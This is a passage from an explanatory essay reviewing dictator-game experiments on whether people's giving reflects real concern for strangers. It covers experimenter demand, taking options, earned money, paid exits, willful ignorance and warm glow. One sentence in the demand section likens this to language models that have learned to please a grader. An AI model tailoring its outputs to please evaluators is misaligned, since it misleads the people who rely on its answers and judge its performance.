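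The elaborate procedure may reduce giving for reasons unrelated to reputation. It can add to people's doubts about whether gifts reach anyone. Winking found such doubts on a message board for online workers, and he added a line to the instructions promising that another participant would really get the money. The precautions may also hint that keeping the money is expected. Winking suggests that his own privacy rules might have led people to give less by drawing attention to that option. A cardboard box that hides whether a person keeps $10 could easily do the same. If so, double-blind sessions remove a hint to give but introduce a hint to keep, and the 10% is not a pure measure of concern for the recipient.

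### Telling dictators what the experimenter expects

Even when the experimenter can't find out who gave what, a participant may still try to help the experiment succeed. Experimenter demand is probably impossible to remove, because people can infer something about the researcher's interests from any instructions. Language models that have learned to please a grader raise a similar difficulty. In 2018, de Quidt, Haushofer and Roth proposed a way to put bounds on experimenter demand.

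Their idea was to add hints deliberately, in both directions. The ordinary instructions may nudge dictators by some unknown amount. The researcher tells one group that she expects them to give more than they normally would, and another that she expects them to give less. If these statements are at least as strong as any hint in the ordinary instructions, the amount people would give without hints lies between the two groups' averages. If those averages are close, hints in the ordinary instructions can't have distorted the original result much. The method depends on that assumption about strength and on people following the hints rather than defying them.

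*No Evidence of Experimenter Demand Effects in Three Online Psychology Experiments* (Woodley, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues, 2026) summarises results from this method among online workers. In the dictator game, telling people that the researchers expected more giving raised gifts by 0.26 standard deviations, while telling them that the researchers expected less had practically no effect (0.02 standard deviations). Such statements had no significant effect in nine of the eleven games in the 2018 study. A stronger statement, that participants would be doing the researchers a favour by acting in a certain way, consistently changed behaviour, by 0.23 to 1.06 standard deviations depending on the game.

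Woodley and colleagues repeated the dictator game with the milder statements because it was one of the few games in which they had changed people's behavior. They recruited 751 experienced American users of Prolific, a website where people take part in studies for pay, and gave each $1 to divide with another user. Afterwards, they asked participants whether they thought the hypothesis was that people would send a large share or a small one.

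| What participants read | Thought the hypothesis was a large share | Average gift |
|---|---|---|
| "We expect" people to give more than normal | 57% | 35 cents |
| Nothing about expectations | 14% | 32 cents |
| "We expect" people to give less than normal | 7% | 31 cents |

The statements clearly changed what people believed about the study, but neither changed giving significantly. By the logic of the 2018 method, people would give between 31 and 35 cents without any hints, so this kind of demand could account for only a few cents of the usual gift.

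The title of the 2026 study slightly overstates its dictator-game results. Telling people to expect more giving raised gifts by 0.13 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval of −0.04 to 0.31, which includes the earlier estimate of 0.26. The gap between the two groups who read opposite statements was also close to statistically significant. The researchers pooled the dictator game with two other experiments to conclude that effects above 0.2 standard deviations are unlikely. One measured whether participants would quit a job infecting animals for medical research, and the other measured whether they felt warmer towards their own political side after seeing images flashed too quickly for most people to identify. In both, the hints again changed beliefs about the hypothesis but did not significantly affect the answers.

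A small average effect of demand can also reflect a larger effect on the people who notice it. The statement about giving more changed the beliefs of about 43% of participants. If it affected giving only by changing beliefs, the average increase of 3.4 cents would mean an increase of about 8 cents among those participants, or about 18 cents at the top of the confidence interval.

The setting probably matters too, since online participants never meet the researcher and have little reason to do them a favour. Woodley and colleagues cite a 2025 meta-analysis by Coles and colleagues in which revealing the hypothesis moved responses towards it by 0.21 standard deviations on average. The participants were mostly students who took part in person, and the effects were smaller online. A weak effect on Prolific is therefore reassuring for online experiments, but it is weaker evidence about a student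 who collects her envelope from a professor.

### The hint in the question itself

In the group that read nothing about expectations, 86% thought the researchers had predicted a small share. This is evidence against the idea that the ordinary instructions make people think the experimenter predicts generosity, although participants answered after deciding how much to give and may have reasoned from their own gifts. But people can think the experimenter predicts selfishness and still feel that she would think better of them for sharing. The stronger statements in the 2018 study, which asked for a favour, come closer to this kind of pressure, and people did respond to them.

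Neither kind of statement removes the hint that List sees in the situation itself. Every participant in the 2026 dictator game received $1 and was asked about dividing it with a stranger. Because all three groups faced this same situation, comparing them cannot show how much it contributed to the 32 cents that people gave without any added hint. Researchers have to change the task to find that out.

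Another approach is to have the same people play repeatedly so that they get used to the game. Brosig-Koch, Riechmann and Weimann (2017), in *The dynamics of behavior in modified dictator games*, invited 40 students in Magdeburg, Germany, to three rounds of double-blind sessions, four weeks apart. Thirty-five completed all three. In four of the games, both players started with 500 points, worth about €3.33, and the dictator could take any or all of the recipient's points in steps of 50. Depending on the game, the dictator gained between half a point and two points for each point taken.

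In the first round, dictators took an average of 302 points per game, leaving recipients with about 198. A month later they took 425, leaving about 75, and in the third round they took 496, leaving fewer than 4. In four other games, dictators could give away some of their own 500 points, which would have left them with less than the recipient. They gave almost nothing in these games from the start.

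A fixed concern for recipients cannot easily explain this. The dictators knew that each round had new recipients, so anyone who had cared about the first recipient's money had the same reason to care about the last one's. The researchers also did not increase the secrecy between rounds, although the dictators may have trusted it more once they saw that their choices had no consequences.

Brosig-Koch and colleagues' first explanation is fading demand. People who come to a laboratory for the first time do not know how to behave, so they look for clues, and a game about dividing money suggests that the experimenter is testing their altruism. As the situation becomes familiar, these clues influence them less. The second explanation is moral licensing, in which people who have behaved well feel entitled to be more selfish afterwards. The researchers suspect that both contributed but cannot tell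 from their data how much each did.

The pattern fits fading demand slightly better than it fits people balancing good deeds against bad ones. When Brañas-Garza and colleagues had people play 16 dictator games in one session, they gave less after a generous choice and more after a selfish one, with no overall decline. If the Magdeburg students had been doing the same, some should have become more generous again after taking nearly everything, but 28 of the 35 never reduced the amount they took from one round to the next.

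A third possibility is that students had a rough idea of how much they should give over the whole series of sessions and gave that full amount in the first month. Bolton and colleagues found something similar within a single session, where dictators who played ten $1 games gave about as much in total as dictators who played one $10 game. The Magdeburg students knew they might have to come back, but not how often.

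Giving has also fallen with repetition in other studies. In another experiment by Brañas-Garza and colleagues, 129 economics students gave much less at the end of their first year than at the beginning, though by then they had studied economics and got to know one another. In a meta-analysis, Engel also found that people give less when they play repeatedly. Whatever the cause, a researcher who runs the game once with newcomers will probably record more giving than the same people would show after a few more sessions.

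## Letting the dictator take money, and making the money earned

In the standard game, giving nothing is the most selfish choice a dictator can make, so anyone who wants to seem decent, even to herself, has to give something. Experimenters can change this by adding a taking option, which lets the dictator take money from the recipient. They can also have people work for the money, so that nobody is dividing a windfall. Both changes greatly reduce giving, but for different reasons.

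### List's four games

List ran four versions of the game with students at the University of Maryland in 2005. In the baseline, both players received $5, and the dictator received another $5, any part of which she could give to the recipient in 50-cent steps. The second version also let her take $1 from the recipient. The third let her take up to $5, which put neither giving nor taking in the middle of her range of choices. The fourth kept the $5 taking option, but players first earned their money, $10 for dictators and $5 for recipients, by sorting mail for half an hour for a charity's fund-raising drive. Each student took part in only one version.

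| What the dictator could do | Dictators | Share who gave anything | Average transfer | Recipient's average final sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Give up to $5 | 24 | 71% | $1.33 | $6.33 |
| Give up to $5 or take $1 | 46 | 35% | $0.33 | $5.33 |
| Give or take up to $5 | 50 | 10% | −$2.48 | $2.52 |
| Give or take up to $5, with earned money | 47 | 6% | −$1.00 | $4.00 |

In the baseline game, dictators gave an average of about 27% of the $5 they could share, which is typical of dictator games. Adding the option to take $1 halved the share of dictators who gave. When dictators could take up to $5, only five of the 50 gave anything, and the median dictator took $4.50.

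Even so, many dictators avoided the most selfish choice. List's averages imply that only 10 of the 46 dictators who could take $1 did so, so the other 36 passed up at least a dollar. Those who could take $5 left the recipient with about half of that amount on average. Nearly twice as many people took the $5 as took the $1, which List interprets as a moral cost of behaving selfishly. If that cost is the same whatever the amount taken, it is between $1 and $5 for many people.

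### Why fixed preferences can't explain the fall

Take again the dictator who has $10 and whose recipient has $5, and let *g* be the transfer, which is negative if she takes money. The altruism formula, with weight *a* on the recipient's money, becomes

U = (1 − a) ln(10 − g) + a ln(5 + g)

The best transfer satisfies (1 − a)/(10 − g) = a/(5 + g), which simplifies to g = 15a − 5. A dictator with a = 0.4 therefore gives $1, which scores 2.035, compared with 2.025 for doing nothing and 1.993 for taking $1. Taking more scores lower still, so adding those options to the list should not change her choice.

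According to this formula, everyone with a weight above one-third gives money in both games. Those with lower weights give nothing in the baseline, where they cannot take, and start taking once they can. The average transfer should therefore fall when taking is allowed, but the share of dictators who give should stay the same. Inequity aversion leads to the same prediction. In List's experiment, however, that share fell from 71% to 35% and then to 10%.

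A fixed preference could still produce some of this fall if it had two peaks. Engelmann and Strobel suggest this might happen, for example, if some people attach special value to an exactly equal split. Suppose a dictator values equality at $4. In the baseline she can keep $10, or give $2.50 and have $7.50 plus equality, which is worth $11.50 to her, so she gives. If she can also take $5, she can have $15, so she takes it. Her preferences haven't changed, but equality now costs her $7.50 instead of $2.50.

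A giver with a fixed ranking of the payoffs would never respond to a taking option by doing nothing, because she could have done nothing before and chose not to. With fixed rankings, a taking option can therefore reduce giving only if some givers switch to taking. About 22% of dictators took the dollar when they could. Even if all of them would otherwise have given, 49% of dictators should still have given, but only 35% did. Some people apparently moved from giving to doing nothing because they could now have done something worse. But the baseline had only 24 dictators, so this 14-point gap could be chance, and List's data alone don't rule out every fixed ranking.

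### Bardsley's comparison

While his paper was being vetted, List learned of a similar, earlier experiment, later published in Bardsley (2008), *Dictator game giving: altruism or artefact?* In the treatment closest to List's, dictators could give up to seven units of money or take up to two. According to Engelmann and Strobel, adding a taking option reduced giving in two of Bardsley's experiments, but the reductions were not statistically significant.

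Bardsley found a clearer effect by comparing a game in which dictators could only give with one in which they could only take. In both games, the dictator started with £10 and the recipient with £5. In the taking game, the dictator could take up to £3. About 55% of dictators gave something in the giving game. Someone who would pay for the recipient to have more than £5 should not want to leave them with less, so at least that many dictators should have taken nothing in the taking game, but only about 15% did.

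Engelmann and Strobel show that most of the discrepancy comes from people who chose something between the most selfish and the fairest option. About 45% of dictators made the most selfish choice in each game. About 25% equalised payoffs in the giving game, and 15% took nothing in the taking game. That gap is fairly small, especially as dictators in the taking game could not reach an equal split and paid more for the fairest option they had. The people in between may have been compromising between self-interest and fairness, and judging fairness by the range of options in front of them. They could then see it as decent to pass a little when they could pass nothing, or to take only £1 when they could take £3.

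Bardsley considers a similar explanation, that people judge each option against the others available, but thinks the data better fit the view that giving is an artefact of the experiment. On that view, participants give because the game makes it seem that they are expected to.

Engel's meta-analysis seemed to contradict these results because it found no significant effect of taking options. Zhang and Ortmann (2014), in *The effects of the take-option in dictator-game experiments*, traced this null result to Engel's coding and found a statistically significant effect large enough to matter.

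### A different rule for a different range

List's explanation is that people infer from the range of options which norm applies. Doing nothing is completely selfish when a dictator can only give, but it is fairly good behavior when she could also have taken money.

A simpler game shows how this could work. Suppose the dictator can only give $1 or do nothing, and people rate the social appropriateness of giving at 0.5 and of doing nothing at −0.5. A dictator who values each point of appropriateness at $4 gains $4 worth by giving, which is more than the dollar she gives up. Now suppose she can also take $5. People rate taking at −0.9 and, compared with that, now rate doing nothing at 0.4 and giving at 0.6. Giving now gains her only 80 cents' worth of appropriateness, so she keeps her dollar. She doesn't take the $5 either, because she would lose $5.20 worth of appropriateness. She has stopped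 giving even though her concern for norms hasn't changed and she never cared about the recipient's payoff.

These ratings are invented, but Krupka and Weber collected real ones, partly to explain the results of List and Bardsley. In all the experiments they examined, raters considered an equal split the most appropriate choice, but the ratings of other actions varied between versions. Krupka and Weber conclude that these differences account for almost all of the surprising changes in behaviour. They also report that none of the leading payoff-based models could account for all of those changes.

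Erkut, Nosenzo and Sefton (2015), in *Identifying social norms using coordination games: spectators vs. stakeholders*, asked dictators, recipients and people with no stake in the outcome to rate how appropriate actions were, and found that the three groups gave much the same answers. The ratings therefore seem to capture a shared view rather than what suits each person's role in the game. They don't show why a dictator conforms to that view, and people may consider an action inappropriate precisely because it hurts the recipient.

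### Whose money is it?

Alternatively, dictators may not know who owns the money. Someone who can only give may think a windfall belongs partly to both players. When the experimenter also lets her take the other player's money, she may infer that all of it is hers.

Cappelen, Nielsen and colleagues (2012), in *Give and Take in Dictator Games*, tested this by making ownership clear. They recruited Danish adults aged 21 to 84 through the national statistics office and ran the game online, double-blind. They gave each pair 300 kroner (about $50), provisionally assigning 200 to the dictator and 100 to the recipient. Some dictators could give up to 100 kroner, and others could give or take up to 100.

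For half the pairs, the money was a windfall. In the other half, each player earned 150 kroner for the same work, counting orange cells in a grid. The dictator still started with 200 kroner and could pass 50 to restore what each had earned. If uncertainty about ownership explained the effect of letting dictators take money, that effect should have shrunk or disappeared among pairs who had earned their money.

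| Origin of the money | Gave something when they could only give | Gave something when they could also take |
|---|---|---|
| Windfall | 73.9% | 33.9% |
| Earned equally by both players | 70.8% | 35.6% |

The fall was about 40 percentage points with a windfall and 35 with earned money, a difference that could easily be due to chance. It was similar for men and women, for older and younger people, and for those with more and less education. So the effect of taking options is not limited to students, although it was smaller here than in List's experiment. The sample of 430 dictators was too small to rule out a modest contribution from uncertainty about ownership.

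Cappelen and colleagues think two explanations remain. Dictators may follow a norm that depends on the available options, or they may want to signal that they are not completely selfish. Because the procedure was double-blind, a dictator who was signalling would mostly have been trying to convince herself. The two explanations lead to similar predictions here, because how selfish a choice looks depends on the norm.

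### Is taking worse than not giving?

If a dictator with $10 could take a recipient's $5 but takes only $3, she leaves the recipient $2. In *Taking, giving, and impure altruism in dictator games*, Korenok, Millner and Razzolini (2014) ask whether leaving $2 feels the same to her as giving $2. If it does, impure altruism, a mixture of concern for the recipient and warm glow, could explain List's results. A dictator who leaves the recipient's $5 alone would already feel as if she had given $5, so giving another dollar would add little to her satisfaction.

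Korenok and colleagues tested this with games that offered the same final payoffs but had different starting points. With $15 in total, for example, a recipient can end up with $3 because the dictator started with everything and gave $3, or because the recipient started with $5 and the dictator took $2. Recipients tended to end up with more when the dictator had to take more to reach a given division, whereas they should have done equally well in both cases if not taking were equivalent to giving. They conclude that the "cold prickle" of taking is stronger than the warm glow of giving. The result is a problem for any fixed preference over final payoffs, including one with two peaks, because the available payoffs were the same in every game.

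The evidence on this point is mixed. *Gender differences in the giving and taking variants of the dictator game* (Chowdhury, Jeon and Saha, 2017) compared a version in which the dictator started with £10 with one in which the recipient did. In both, the dictator could transfer any amount of the money, and the instructions used the neutral words "transfer" and "access". With 70 dictators in each version, recipients ended up with an average of £2.07 when dictators gave and £2.13 when they took. According to the paper's review of earlier studies, most experiments that keep the possible payoffs the same find no overall difference.

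But this average hid opposite effects in men and women. Men left the recipient £2.12 in the giving version and £1.00 in the taking version, while women left £2.01 and £3.26. In the taking version, most men took everything, and women tended towards an equal split. Both differences between versions were statistically significant. A researcher who compared only the overall averages would have concluded that dictators care only about the final division.

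A dislike of taking can explain why so many dictators in List's experiment left money they could have taken, but it can't by itself explain why gifts disappeared. Someone who dislikes taking can ignore the new options and give $1 as before. To explain the missing gifts, we need something that changes how giving compares with doing nothing, as the norm explanation does. The reluctance to take also faded with practice among the students in Magdeburg, who took nearly everything by their third session.

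### Recipients who choose to play

People outside the laboratory seldom have to decide whether to take money from a stranger who has not asked them for anything. Abraham and Krčál (2026), in *Dictator giving when recipients can opt out*, suspected that giving is unstable because the game is so unlike ordinary life. They thought giving might be steadier if recipients chose to take part, much as people ask for help before they receive it.

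The experiment involved 288 students in Brno, in the Czech Republic. Dictators started with €15 and recipients with €5. In two of the four versions, chance determined whether the recipient entered the game, and in the other two the recipient decided. A recipient who stayed out kept the €5. Dictators chose how much to transfer if the recipient entered, before learning whether the recipient had. They could give up to €8, and in one version of each pair they could also take up to €3.

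| How recipients entered | Gave something when they could only give | Gave something when they could also take |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 64% | 42% |
| By choice | 50% | 43% |

With passive recipients, the taking option reduced the share of givers by 22 percentage points, just short of statistical significance. When recipients chose to enter, the drop was only 7 points and could easily be due to chance. Abraham and Krčál suggest the version with voluntary entry may be a steadier measure of people's concern for others.

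The evidence for this is thin. Each version had between 33 and 38 dictators, and the researchers found no significant difference between the two drops when they checked. When taking was possible, dictators gave about equally often whether or not the recipient had chosen to enter. In the versions without taking, they gave less often to recipients who had chosen to enter. The effect may look smaller when taking is possible simply because fewer people give in the first place.

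The experiment is more informative about what dictators think recipients expect. In List's account, taking options work by changing both players' expectations. The Brno dictators guessed how much their recipients expected. With passive recipients, their average guess fell from a gift of about €1 to a loss of about 70 cents once taking was possible. With volunteers, who had chosen to enter, it fell only from a gift of €1.77 to one of 96 cents. Yet when dictators could take, they treated the two groups almost identically, taking an average of 32 cents from volunteers and 24 cents from passive recipients. Their beliefs about recipients' expectations therefore seem to have had little influence on what they did. The similar treatment also suggests that they didn't reward volunteers for trusting them.

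About as many dictators made the most selfish choice with the taking option as without it. The figures were 32% and 36% with passive recipients, and 43% and 50% with volunteers. This resembles Bardsley's result. Some dictators take as much as the rules allow, wherever the limit lies, and the rest choose something less selfish from the available range.

### Earned money

Cherry and colleagues suspected that people are generous with windfalls because they don't really see the money as their own. They had dictators earn the money by answering quiz questions, and those who did better had $40 to divide instead of $10.

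When the procedure was also double-blind, giving almost disappeared. Engelmann and Strobel report that 92% of dictators with $10 and 97% of those with $40 gave nothing, and that nobody gave more than a fifth of the money. Cherry and colleagues themselves report that 95% of dictators overall behaved as self-interest predicts, a far higher share than in earlier experiments with similar secrecy but windfall money. Even without complete secrecy, dictators with earned money were more selfish than those in previous studies.

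This result is as hard to reconcile with the altruism formula as the effect of letting dictators take money. The formula contains only the players' final sums of money, so it predicts that a dictator who gives $2 from a $10 windfall will also give $2 from $10 of earnings. She might reasonably want compensation for the effort of taking a quiz, but that can hardly explain why almost everyone gave nothing.

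Cherry and colleagues conclude that people behave as economic theory predicts when their money is legitimately theirs. On that reading, people are artificially generous with money they didn't earn, and their choices with earned money show how little they care about strangers. But earning money also gives the dictator a better claim to it. She may believe that people should keep what they have worked for, and so keep her own $10 for the same reason she would not take someone else's.

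List's last version helps to distinguish these explanations, because both players had earned their money and the dictator could take up to $5. Dictators took less than they did from a windfall, whereas they should have taken more if earning money simply made people more selfish. Of the 47 dictators, 31 neither gave nor took anything, 13 took money and 3 gave some. Recipients ended up with $4.00 on average, compared with $2.52 when nobody had earned anything. Someone who looked only at the share of givers, which fell from 10% to 6%, would think that earned money had made dictators slightly less generous.

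Most of them seem to have respected the division that existed before they chose. Not everyone would call that division fair, since List paid dictators twice as much as recipients for the same task. Cappelen and colleagues paid both players equally because people may disagree about who is entitled to what when pay is unequal. In their experiment, 71% of dictators gave some of their earned money when they couldn't take, almost the same share as with a windfall. So working for money does not by itself end giving, even in a double-blind game. The Danish dictators had more money than they had earned and their recipients had less, whereas the dictators in *Hardnose the Dictator* divided money that they alone had earned.

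The two experiments also differed in that one used a broad sample of Danish adults and the other had its dictators earn unequal sums in a quiz. Still, both results fit the view that dictators consider who deserves the money, and neither fits the view that they put a fixed weight on the recipient's payoff. The 95% who gave nothing are therefore weak evidence that people lack non-reciprocal concern. The recipient had done nothing to earn the money and, as far as the dictator knew, had no particular need for it. A dictator could keep all her earnings under those conditions and still help someone in trouble. Another could share a windfall because keeping it all seemed unfair, without caring what happened to the recipient.

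## Separating concern for the recipient from other reasons to give

A dictator who cares only about the recipient's welfare has no reason to hide the game from the recipient. She would not pass up a chance to share, she would want to know how her choice affects the recipient, and she would keep her money if giving it could not make the recipient better off. Researchers have tested each of these predictions, mostly by offering dictators an option that would appeal only to someone with other motives.

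### Paying to leave quietly

Dana, Cain and Dawes (2006), in *What you don't know won't hurt me*, let dictators opt out of the game after deciding how much to give. Forty students at Carnegie Mellon University, who had just finished a different paid task, each divided $10 with someone else in the room. Before telling the recipients anything, the experimenters offered the dictators a choice they had not mentioned earlier. Each dictator could either let the division stand, in which case the recipient would read the full instructions, or take $9 and leave, in which case the recipient would get nothing and never learn that there had been a game.

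Leaving with $9 makes no sense on the payoffs alone. A selfish dictator could stay and keep all $10, and one who cares about the recipient could stay, keep $9 and give the recipient $1. Yet 11 of the 40 dictators left, as did 9 of 21 when the researchers repeated the experiment. Of the 43 dictators in the two experiments who had decided to give something, 17 (40%) left instead and gave nothing.

These dictators might have been glad to escape a difficult decision, or they might have thought that the experimenters wanted them to use the exit. To check, the researchers ran a private version in which the recipient received any gift as an "additional payment" for the earlier task, with a note of thanks and no mention of a game. Both explanations apply equally well to this version, but only one of 24 dictators left, and that person had given nothing. So the dictators who left in the original version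 had paid a dollar to keep the recipient from knowing about the game.

Dana and colleagues suggest a formula in which a dictator loses points for departing from what she thinks the recipient expects:

U = own − s × (gap between the expected gift and the actual gift)

Suppose she thinks the recipient expects $5. Keeping everything scores 10 − 5s, giving $5 scores 5, and leaving scores 9, because a recipient who doesn't know about the game expects nothing. If she couldn't leave, she would keep the $10 with s = 0.5, for a score of 7.5, and split it evenly with s = 1.5, for a score of 5. Leaving scores higher in both cases. The formula therefore explains why both stingy and generous dictators chose to leave.

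This explanation can't account for everyone, because it predicts that anyone who was giving more than a dollar would leave, yet 26 of the 43 givers stayed and paid. The dictators who stayed, including those who kept everything, gave about $2.30 on average, close to the average before the exit was offered. The 26 givers who stayed, 43% of all the dictators, did what a person moved by concern would do. Some of them may have stayed for the warm glow, or because they liked the idea of a stranger learning that somebody had been kind, so 43% is closer to an upper limit on the share moved by concern than an estimate of it.

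The open offer may also have given people the idea of leaving. Winking's online dictators had to notice for themselves that they could secretly keep everything, and few seem to have done it. Winking found this surprising, since so many givers in the exit experiments had chosen a similar option.

Expectations can also discourage giving. Some of the Carnegie Mellon students said afterwards that one ought to keep all $10 and that others expected it. Dana and colleagues think such people may be reluctantly selfish, in which case we can't infer motives from a gift of nothing any better than from a gift of $5.

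### Staying out of the game

Lazear, Malmendier and Weber (2012) let people choose between playing a dictator game and taking a sum equal to the endowment. Opting out brought no financial gain, so anyone who wanted to share had a reason to play. Far fewer people shared when they could opt out. The researchers distinguish between willing sharers, reluctant sharers who give when they are in the game but would prefer not to play, and people who don't share in either case.

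The experimenters also raised the endowment for those who agreed to play. This drew people in, but mainly those who shared least. A reluctant sharer who gives $3 whenever she plays keeps $7 of a $10 endowment, so she needs an endowment of more than $13 to do better than taking $10 and not playing. Someone who never shares will play for $10.50. A small increase therefore attracts people who never share before it attracts reluctant sharers.

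Gaertner found the same reluctance outside the dictator game in a 1973 field experiment, which Dana and colleagues describe. A caller whose voice suggested that he was Black phoned white liberals and conservatives, apparently by mistake, told them he had used his last dime, and asked them to call a tow truck for him. Liberals were more likely than conservatives to help once he had asked, but they were also more likely to hang up before he could. A person who wanted stranded motorists to get help would have stayed on the line. Gaertner thought the liberals helped because refusing would have made them look racist.

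Cain and colleagues estimated in 2014 that about half of all sharing in experiments, mostly in dictator games, is reluctant, a little higher than the 40% of givers who took the exit at Carnegie Mellon. Reluctant givers may still care about the recipient. People may avoid a beggar because they care and find the encounter painful, although a person moved by concern alone would not avoid the beggar to escape that pain.

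### Choosing not to know

In 2007, Dana, Weber and Kuang tested whether dictators want to know how their choices affect the recipient. Dictators chose between option A, which paid them $6, and option B, which paid them $5. In the baseline, A gave the recipient $1 and B gave the recipient $5, and 74% of dictators gave up a dollar to choose B. Other dictators had the same payoffs but could not initially see the recipient's. The recipient's payoffs were equally likely to match the baseline or to be swapped, which made A better for both players. Dictators could click a button to see the recipient's payoffs for free.

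A dictator who would happily give up $1 so that the recipient gets $4 more should click. If she doesn't, both options give the recipient $3 on average, so paying a dollar for B achieves nothing. If she does, she has an even chance of learning that her dollar would help, and otherwise she can take the $6 without hurting the recipient. But *Willful Ignorance in Social Decisions* (Grossman and Hua, 2025) reports that 44% of the dictators didn't click. When the two players' interests conflicted, only 37% of dictators chose B, half the share in the baseline. It seems that about half of those who behave fairly when they are shown the consequences would not look for them themselves, though the fraction is rough because the groups were small.

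Clicking takes a little effort and delays the payment, and people tend to judge harmful actions more harshly than equally harmful omissions. Any of these could explain the result even if dictators had no wish to remain ignorant. Larson and Capra (2009), in *Exploiting moral wiggle room*, therefore had each dictator open one of two folders. One showed the recipient's payoffs and the other hid them, so both choices took the same effort. They also hid all decisions from the experimenter. 53% of dictators opened the folder that hid the payoffs. When interests conflicted, 22% chose the fair option, compared with 78% of dictators who knew the payoffs from the start.

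In the original 2007 experiment, 75% of dictators who looked and found a conflict chose the fair option. In Larson and Capra's folder version, run with students at Emory University, only 40% did. Larson and Capra suggest that their dictators felt less guilty because the recipient could not know whether they had looked. But their experiment had only 27 pairs, so chance is an equally good explanation.

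*Ignorance by choice* (Vu, Soraperra and colleagues, 2023), a meta-analysis of 33,603 decisions by 6,531 people, provides the best estimate of the overall effect. About 40% of participants avoided information they could easily have had, and altruistic choices were 15.6 percentage points less common than when everyone received the information. The drop in the original experiment was 37 points, more than twice as large, so that experiment overstated how much generosity falls when people can avoid the information.

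Some people who stay ignorant aren't looking for an excuse. Grossman and Hua report ignorance rates between 16% and 73% in 14 studies, and small details of the design account for some of the spread. In one experiment, ignorance fell sharply when people had to choose actively whether to look, and again when they would see the payoffs unless they declined. In another, it fell when the decision to look had its own screen. This suggests that some people don't notice the button or don't think it matters. Inattention can't explain all of it, since people readily click when ignorance would no longer serve as an excuse, and in some studies they stay ignorant even when it costs them money. But a failure to look is weaker evidence of selfishness than the 2007 experiment made it seem.

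### Giving when the gift changes nothing

Dictators who stay, look and give may still be doing it for the warm glow. To separate this motive from concern for the recipient, a utility function needs three ingredients:

U = u(own money, total the charity receives, own gift)

A pure altruist cares about her own money and the total the charity receives, while a person moved only by warm glow cares about her own money and the size of her gift. Crumpler and Grossman separated these motives by fixing the charity's total. Each participant chose one of ten charities, which would receive exactly $10 however much she gave, and then divided another $10 between herself and that charity. For every dollar she gave, the experimenter gave a dollar less. A pure altruist would keep the whole $10, because a gift would leave her with less money without increasing the charity's total.

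Of the 102 participants who showed in a later question that they understood their gifts would not help the charity, 57% gave something, and the average gift was about 20% of the endowment. Crumpler and Grossman compare this with the 30% to 50% that people gave in similar experiments where gifts did help the charity, and conclude that warm glow accounts for a substantial part of charitable giving.

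Other motives could have produced some of these gifts. A donation saved the experimenter money, so it may have been a kindness to him or a response to what he seemed to want. Confusion may also explain some gifts, because someone who misunderstood the rules could only err by giving too much. In the first two sessions, 77% of those who understood gave something. The researchers then added a short quiz just before the decision, and in the remaining sessions 51% did. Participants in the early sessions could also have their names listed as donors, so the quiz may not explain the whole drop. Still, about half of the people who had just worked out that their gift would achieve nothing gave anyway. *An Experimental Investigation of Intrinsic Motivations for Giving* (2011) addresses kindness to the experimenter by having the same people also play a game in which the experimenters are the recipients.

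Subtracting the 20% from a typical charitable gift does not measure concern, because a person with two reasons to give, each of which alone would lead to a $3 gift, does not necessarily give $6. The design can't identify concern anyway, because pure altruists and selfish people would both give nothing, as 43% of participants did.

Researchers can study concern for final payoffs and warm glow by changing how much the recipient already has and seeing whether gifts fall. Suppose an outside donor gives the recipient an extra dollar at the giver's expense. A giver who cares only about final payoffs should give a dollar less. A giver moved only by warm glow has no such reason to cut her gift if she doesn't feel that she gave the extra dollar. Crumpler and Grossman cite two laboratory experiments in which gifts fell by roughly 70 cents per dollar. On that evidence, most of the response looks like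 concern for the recipient's final payoff.

A 2005 experiment by Eckel, Grossman and Johnston makes this harder to believe. Participants started with $18 and a charity with $2, or participants with $15 and the charity with $5. Some were told only these amounts. Others were told that they had started with $20 and that a tax had taken the difference and given it to the charity. A pure altruist should have given $3 less when the charity started with $5, whether or not anyone mentioned a tax. The larger transfer did reduce gifts dollar for dollar among participants who knew about the tax, but it had no effect on the others. The researchers infer that people get a warm glow from money they feel they have given, including through taxes. A norm would explain the result just as well, since someone who thinks she owes the charity $5 may count the tax towards it. Under either explanation, people care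 little about how much the charity receives.

### A mind built for repeated dealings

Dana and colleagues offer an explanation for why people pay to avoid the bad opinion of a stranger who doesn't know who they are. They suggest that a concern for appearing fair evolved because it usually attracts cooperation and prevents punishment, and that people can't switch it off in the rare cases when it is useless. They cite the philosopher Jon Elster's observation that most people would not pick their noses in view of strangers on a passing train.

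In 2011, Delton, Krasnow, Cosmides and Tooby used a computer simulation to argue that evolution would produce generosity in one-off encounters even if only repeated dealings rewarded it. Their simulated agents met in pairs, and each could give up some benefit to give its partner a larger one. Some pairs met once and others many times. Each agent received a sometimes misleading cue about which kind of pair it was in. In lasting pairs, cooperative agents continued to cooperate only if their partners did. Agents that gained more left more descendants, which inherited their tendency to cooperate, with occasional mutations. Over many generations, the agents came to cooperate often even when the evidence suggested that they would never meet their partner again.

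An agent that is unsure whether it will meet its partner again loses much more by mistaking a lasting relationship for a one-off than by making the opposite mistake. Suppose that the helper loses 1 point and the partner gains 3, and that lasting pairs meet ten times. Two agents that help each other throughout earn 20 points each. An agent that refuses at the start gains 3 points from its partner's first move and then gets nothing, so it ends up 17 points worse off. Helping in a one-off meeting loses it only 1 point. If its partners return help, helping raises its expected score whenever the chance of meeting again is above 1 in 18, or about 6%. If half of all partners never help, the threshold is 1 in 9, so helping can be worthwhile even for an agent that is almost 90% sure it will never see its partner again.

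Zefferman objected in 2014 that this result depends on the few strategies the agents could use. An agent might hold back at the first meeting and start helping once a second meeting shows that the relationship will last. It would risk little on strangers and still get most of the benefits of a long partnership. Zefferman thinks a capacity to learn local norms explains one-shot cooperation better, and the differences Henrich and colleagues found between societies favour this view. A defender of the simulation could plausibly reply that people inherit a tendency to be generous, which experience then adjusts, but the simulation does not predict which societies will be more generous.

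The dictator game also poses problems for the theory. Experimenters tell dictators in writing that they will play once and anonymously, which should push the chance of meeting again below 6% unless the dictators don't believe it or the tendency doesn't respond to written assurances. When List let dictators take money, most stopped giving, although they were no less likely to meet the recipient again. The theory could accommodate this if leaving someone's money alone counts as cooperating when taking is possible, but it would then need the norms, or something like them, to determine what counts as cooperating.

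### Why a motive evolved and what it aims at

Even if the simulation is right about where one-shot generosity comes from, it doesn't show what a dictator wants when she gives away $3. Biologists distinguish the ultimate explanation of a trait, which is why it spread, from the proximate one, which is how it works in the individual. For example, sexual desire spread because sex produces children, but a couple using contraception can feel it without wanting a baby.

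Concern for others could have a similar history. An ancestor who cared about her companions may have been a more reliable partner than one who kept track of favors, and may have received more help as a result. Her concern would then exist because it brought help in return, but her aim would be for her companions to do well. The definition of non-reciprocal concern excludes people who expect repayment, but not people whose concern evolved because their ancestors were repaid.

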